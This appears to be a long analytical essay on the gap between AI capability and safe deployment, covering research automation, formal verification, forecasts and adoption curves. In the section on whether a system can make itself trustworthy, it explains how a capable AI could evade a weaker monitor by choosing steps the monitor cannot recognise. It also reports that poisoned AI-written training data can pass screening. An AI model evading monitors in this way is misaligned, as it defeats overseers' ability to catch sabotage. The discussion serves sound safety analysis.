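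Wear tests on new hardware are hard to speed up. Running a thousand finger joints for a week reveals random defects about as well as running one joint for a thousand weeks, but it doesn't directly reveal wear that begins after two years. Engineers can speed up the wear by overloading the joints, but then they have to show that overloaded joints fail in the same way as normal ones.

Safety research depends heavily on experiments with models, which run at computer speed. This is one reason Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the real system exists. So far, human work has grown. OpenAI's recorded weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Agents may have made each week more productive while also giving researchers more problems to study.

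Approving paperwork takes longer than writing it, and checking and fixing software flaws can likewise take longer than finding them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview listed 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91% of those, and the projects had adopted 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because a serious one took two weeks on average to patch.

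Mythos had rated eight of the published flaws critical, but only one kept that rating after review, because severity depends on how people set up the software, which is hard to tell from the code. Patching went faster for business customers of another Anthropic tool, who used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A business can usually change its own code when it likes, while a fix to an open-source project has to wait for a maintainer, who may be a volunteer.

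### How much of its own research OpenAI has automated

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could do alignment research too.

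The case for rapid deployment also draws on figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which show rapid progress. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help doubled to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied widely by type of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the table's categories are broader than others and may overlap.

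| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Suppose that a project consists of building an environment, launching a training run, monitoring it and analysing the results, and that success at each stage is independent. The chance that agents complete all four without help is

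$$0.29\times0.35\times0.79\times0.58\approx 0.05$$

or about one in 20. If people step in whenever an agent fails, they are needed for two of the four stages on average. OpenAI's agents could thus take over half of the stages and still hardly ever finish a project alone.

The models also cost a lot to run. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. A tenth of researchers used $23,000 a day or more. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but an outside firm would not.

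These success rates are estimates, and OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers choose to hand over. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. People still supply most of the ideas. When researchers named central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

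It is less clear how much faster the models themselves are improving. Each researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, but OpenAI's internal index of its models' abilities has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year from late 2024. The two indices use different tests, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent jump.

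The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR estimated that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, but the interval is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging how far AI can speed up the remaining work.

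Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher will solve the remaining problems. Such a system would lack a child's ability to learn, yet it would have to discover how to make machines learn from experience, a problem people have worked on for most of a century. A researcher needs to learn from failed experiments, even though inventors generally don't need the abilities their inventions provide, as aircraft designers don't need to be able to fly.

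*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues, supports Patel on this. In their tests, frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Both runs used less than half the budget for model use. When the agents reviewed their own work, they found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but they responded mostly by adding caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were reviewing.

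### Proofs for 123 libraries

The best evidence that AI can do some of the remaining safety work comes from a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. It used to be far too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

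Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 widely tested open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which run it on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements, for example that no input of up to 64 megabytes can make the program crash. It then wrote a proof, and a separate program, Rocq, checked every step. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

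The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing had little chance of finding it.

The guarantees are narrow. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that they cover 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a model of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, so the proofs don't directly apply to the versions that most people run. A program that never crashes can also give wrong results, so a tax library could pass this kind of check and still apply last year's rates.

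*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) describes another verified program with bugs outside its proofs. The developers had used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend, running it more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

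Somebody also has to define correct behaviour before an AI can prove anything about it, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application. The definition fits on one line for a compression program, but nobody knows how to write one for "does what its user intends". Formal verification is therefore much better suited to the software around a model, such as the sandbox that contains it, than to the model's goals.

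### Can a system make itself trustworthy?

A basic objection to the fallback claim is that it is circular. People have to trust a system before they can rely on it to make itself trustworthy. Good's condition has the same problem, because a machine that wasn't docile might give us false instructions for controlling it.

A system that writes its own test can wrongly pass it even if the system isn't malicious. Suppose a firm asks its AI tax agent to write the test that will decide whether the agent may work without an accountant. If the agent has misunderstood the rules on mergers, it will probably put the same mistake into the answer key and pass.

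One reply is that many results are easier to check than to produce. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which took almost two weeks and about six billion tokens. Lean then checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the standard statement, so nobody had to trust the agents.

Lean's checker is a small, conventional program that applies fixed rules of logic and doesn't guess, so using it to check another program is less circular than it may seem. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

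This reply is strong for proofs and fairly strong for code and tax returns. It is weaker for research, where the best judges of those two AI-written papers had spent months on the same questions. It is weakest for claims about what a model will do when nobody is watching, because a correct answer and a convincing false one may look the same.

Another reply is that people can use weaker systems they already trust to watch a stronger one. Suppose a weaker system detects 30% of harmful steps, and sabotage takes ten of them. If its chances of detecting each step are independent, it misses all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A clever system would lower the odds of detection by choosing steps that the weaker one can't recognise. Somebody also has to act on the alarm in time, which OpenAI's staff struggled to do in September.

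People can measure how well an AI grader catches errors by planting some. If an accountant slips 300 wrong returns into the pile and the grader catches them all, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1% for errors of that kind. This test works well for honest mistakes but is little help in measuring how often the grader misses deliberate deception, which would take forms the accountant hadn't thought to plant. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still make the model trained on it misaligned.

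The circularity objection therefore fails for a large part of the remaining work. A firm can let an untrusted agent write software, search for bugs or draft a safety case, as long as something other than the agent checks the result. The objection is strongest for judging whether a highly capable system has the goals people intended, which is where they most need help. OpenAI concedes in its September report that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

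## How long the gap may be

People who expect rapid deployment often put the gap at a year or two, while those who expect slow diffusion put it at decades. Both could be right, because the first group may be thinking of the first company that trusts an agent with its own code, and the second of the whole economy. A forecast of the gap is testable only if it specifies the capability, the use, the scale of that use and the safety standard.

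### A good question and a bad one

A question about the length of the gap should be specific enough that people who disagree about the answer will eventually find out who was right. For company tax returns, one such question is how many years will pass between two events. The first is an AI system correctly preparing 95 of 100 randomly chosen Form 1120s. The second is AI agents filing at least half of all American Form 1120s without a person reading them, while a random audit finds no more serious errors than in accountants' returns.

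The question "How long after AGI will AI take over accounting?" is badly formed because it defines neither "AGI" nor "take over". Two people who expect exactly the same events could give different answers, and nothing that happened could prove either of them wrong. One, who thinks AGI arrived in September 2026 and counts drafting as taking over, might answer one year. The other might answer thirty because they wouldn't call it a takeover until most accountants had left the profession.

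Small changes to the question can move the answer by years. If the system only has to handle 1% of returns and an accountant may read each one, the gap could be months, since several firms already sell tax agents on those terms. The gap also depends on which milestone it is measured from. By Ord's half-life formula, at the pace of progress METR has measured since 2023, a system that gets half the returns right should appear about 16 months before one that gets 95% right, so measuring from the earlier one makes the gap that much longer.

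### The 69 years that aren't a gap

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts conducted in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an even chance of full automation of all occupations by 2116. The 69 years between these dates could be mistaken for the gap between capability and adoption.

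The gap between the two dates does not measure how long adoption would take, because respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Full automation required only that machines could be built to do each job better and more cheaply than human workers. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job, and the two dates should be close together.

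Grace and colleagues suspect that the wording caused the difference but say they don't know. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. If so, part of the 69 years reflects a gap they expected, but nobody can tell how much.

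Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers put that year 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

The 2023 answers are also old. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI models settled several famous ones within about three years. Grace wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run another round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

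### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work.

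The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the even chance comes in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians don't combine exactly.)

These dates already include part of the deployment gap, because the system must be affordable and on sale by then. But the definition doesn't require that anyone has bought it or that it meets a safety standard.

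The panel may also underestimate how fast capability will grow. The experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks in an earlier study. If they have again underestimated the pace of capability but not of adoption, the gap will be longer than their forecasts imply.

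The same panel has also forecast adoption. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the question, which is what percentage of American work hours will involve people using generative AI, as measured by a named study or a similar one chosen by expert judges. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. This is a good example of a clear adoption question because it specifies a place, a date, a unit and a judge, but an hour counts regardless of the quality of the AI's work.

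According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey's organisers misreported the answers to another of the panel's questions. The question asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the organisers presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20%. Readers would then think the forecaster saw a 20% chance of rapid progress, when the forecaster had ruled it out. The organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the error didn't affect their main findings.

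Economists expect capable AI to change the economy fairly slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that scenario, the economists' median forecast for American growth by 2050 was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% when they assumed no particular scenario. Price and unreliability can't explain their caution, because the instructions counted a capability only if AI could match people's cost and reliability. To explain their forecasts, the economists pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and to the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

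The economists gave this scenario only a 14% chance, and they were very unsure what would follow from it, with an 80% range for growth in 2050 of 1% to 7% a year. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less from beliefs about how soon it would exist. So even if the experts agreed on the date of AGI, most of their disagreement about the economy would remain.

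### Targets that include deployment

Some forecasters avoid measuring a gap by choosing a target that a system can reach only by being used. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as one such target. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep their power stations running, mine raw materials, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely.

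A model might be able to do all this and still fail the test because people had never put it in charge of enough robots. Cotra considers this an advantage of the test, because it reveals a real disagreement about how quickly industry will automate. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate themselves as soon as they can, with a delay of at most a couple of years. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

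Cotra's argument about the delay is strongest for AI laboratories, which already automate as much of their own research as they can. It is weaker for mines and power stations, which move more slowly and face more regulation, although she replies that AI companies could take over such suppliers. Her forecast is also far bolder than the expert panel's. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 of a system that can do nearly all desk work, and that system would not need to be able to run a mine.

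The AI Futures Project uses a narrower target, the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't require AI to spread through other firms, which is slow, so an Automated Coder can arrive much earlier than a change in the wider economy.

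Neither target measures whether AI is safe to deploy. A company might prefer the Automated Coder to its engineers and still need people to check every change to its most important systems. Cotra chose her target partly because misaligned AIs would have to reach it before they could kill everyone and still survive themselves, so reaching it could be a disaster.

### A billion users and shallow use

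More than a billion people use AI, yet only about a fifth of American firms say they do. Surveys give such different figures because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) both draw on the government's regular survey of firms, while Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, also gives results from a survey of individuals. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are probably keener than most owners. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a poll of small-business staff for the U.S. Chamber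 of Commerce Foundation.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| The same for November 2025 to January 2026, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Individual Americans using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in the four countries using any AI, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey using AI, August 2026 | 86% |
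| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey with AI fully integrated into their core operations | 15% |
| Small-business workers using AI, 2026 | 50% |
| AI users among those workers who automate workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% |

Larger firms use AI more. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026) reports government figures showing that, by August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", so part of the later rise comes from a broader question.

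National adoption figures also depend on how adoption is measured. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) puts adoption at 61% of the population in Singapore and 28.3% in the United States. The US figure is well below the 41% who report using generative AI for work, even though that counts only one kind of use.

A person can start using a chatbot immediately and without permission, but a firm has to approve the tool, connect it to its files and decide who checks the results. Staff often don't wait for that. In the small-business poll, 19% of workers said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited direction from the organisation. A manager may therefore truthfully report that the firm hasn't adopted AI even though many of its staff use it.

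Most use is also shallow. Of the American firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never did. The closest available measure of work that people delegate without review is the 6% in the last row of the table. That is about 3% of all workers polled, since only half of them use AI, and "minimal" involvement may still include a quick check.

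This helps explain why AI has so far had little measurable effect on productivity. In the four-country survey, 89% of firms reported no effect over the previous three years. Firms expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three, though 60% expected none. If 40% of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, it assists 4% of all work. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the total saving is 1%, which a firm could easily miss in its accounts. The survey ended in January 2026, before the year's strongest agents appeared, so it can't measure their effect on firms that use them heavily.

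Even when people use AI heavily, much of its output can still need checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that agents may soon propose hypotheses and design experiments for scientists, and calls validation the new bottleneck in science.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. If a laboratory's staff think of ten testable ideas a month and test eight, their backlog grows by two a month. If AI then doubles the ideas to twenty and helps the staff test ten, they test more than before, but their backlog grows by ten a month.

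*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the validation bottleneck. Mathematicians can already use the proof language Lean to check results with little effort. In some laboratories, software can order physical experiments much as it would call any other online service. Clinical trials still need patients, though AI may help find them sooner by searching medical records. The gap may therefore be short in mathematics and long in medicine, even with the same model.

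### How steep is the curve?

The share of people or firms that use a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where S is the share at time *t*, t₀ is the date when it reaches half, and *k* sets the speed. The odds of adoption, S/(1 − S), grow by a factor of eᵏ each year. They are 1/9 when the share is 10% and 9 when it is 90%, so they have to grow 81-fold in between, and the time this takes is

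$$T=\frac{\ln 81}{k}\approx\frac{4.4}{k}$$

If *k* is 0.5, going from 10% to 90% takes 8.8 years. If *k* is 1.5, it takes 2.9 years.

Any two figures from the same survey give an estimate of *k*. The table applies the formula to four pairs. The first pair comes from Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, and the others come from sources cited above.

| Measure | Change | *k* | Time from 10% to 90% |
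|---|---|---|---|
| US working-age adults using generative AI at work every day | 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025 | 0.05 | 95 years |
| US work hours with AI assistance, as experts forecast | 4% in 2025 to 18% in 2030 | 0.33 | 13 years |
| US firms using AI in any function, by their own plans | 18% to 22% in six months | 0.5 | 8.8 years |
| Small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey | 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026 | 0.8 | 5.6 years |

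The 95-year figure is unreliable because a change of half a percentage point in one year could easily be noise. Plans are also weaker evidence than actual use. But every estimate is 0.5 or lower except the one from Goldman Sachs's keen small businesses, and none is close to 1.5.

Data from the next year or two should help to decide between a *k* of 0.5 and a *k* of 1.5. If 20% of American firms used AI in May 2026, the share a year later should be about 29% at the lower value and about 53% at the higher. Among small-business workers who use AI, the share who automate workflows with minimal involvement should rise in a year from 6% to about 10% at the lower value and 22% at the higher.

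Evidence for the slow value would include adopters still using AI in only a few functions, large firms trailing start-ups by many months, and each new use needing its own contract or approval. Evidence for the fast value would include software suppliers switching on capable agents in products firms already own, insurers starting to cover unreviewed work routinely, and firms moving quickly from pilot projects to whole departments.

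Spending already seems to be growing faster than the rates in the surveys. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years from a small base, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.3. One company can grow by winning customers from its rivals or by selling more to existing ones, so its revenue growth doesn't measure adoption. Still, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters had been about right on benchmarks in 2025 but had underestimated revenue growth.

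The formula also measures time only from 10% adoption. Getting from 1% to 10% takes another 4.8 years if *k* is 0.5 and 1.6 years if it is 1.5, and the curve doesn't show how long a technology may stay below 1%. The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology and that *k* stays constant, although a better model or a bad accident could change *k* suddenly.

Adoption figures don't measure safety. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. Epic's sepsis alarm spread widely before anyone tested it independently. A forecaster answering the question about Form 1120 would also need figures from audits of the returns. If agents were filing half of all returns by 2031 but their serious errors didn't fall to the accountants' level until 2034, a forecaster who used only the adoption curve would put the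 end of the gap three years too early.
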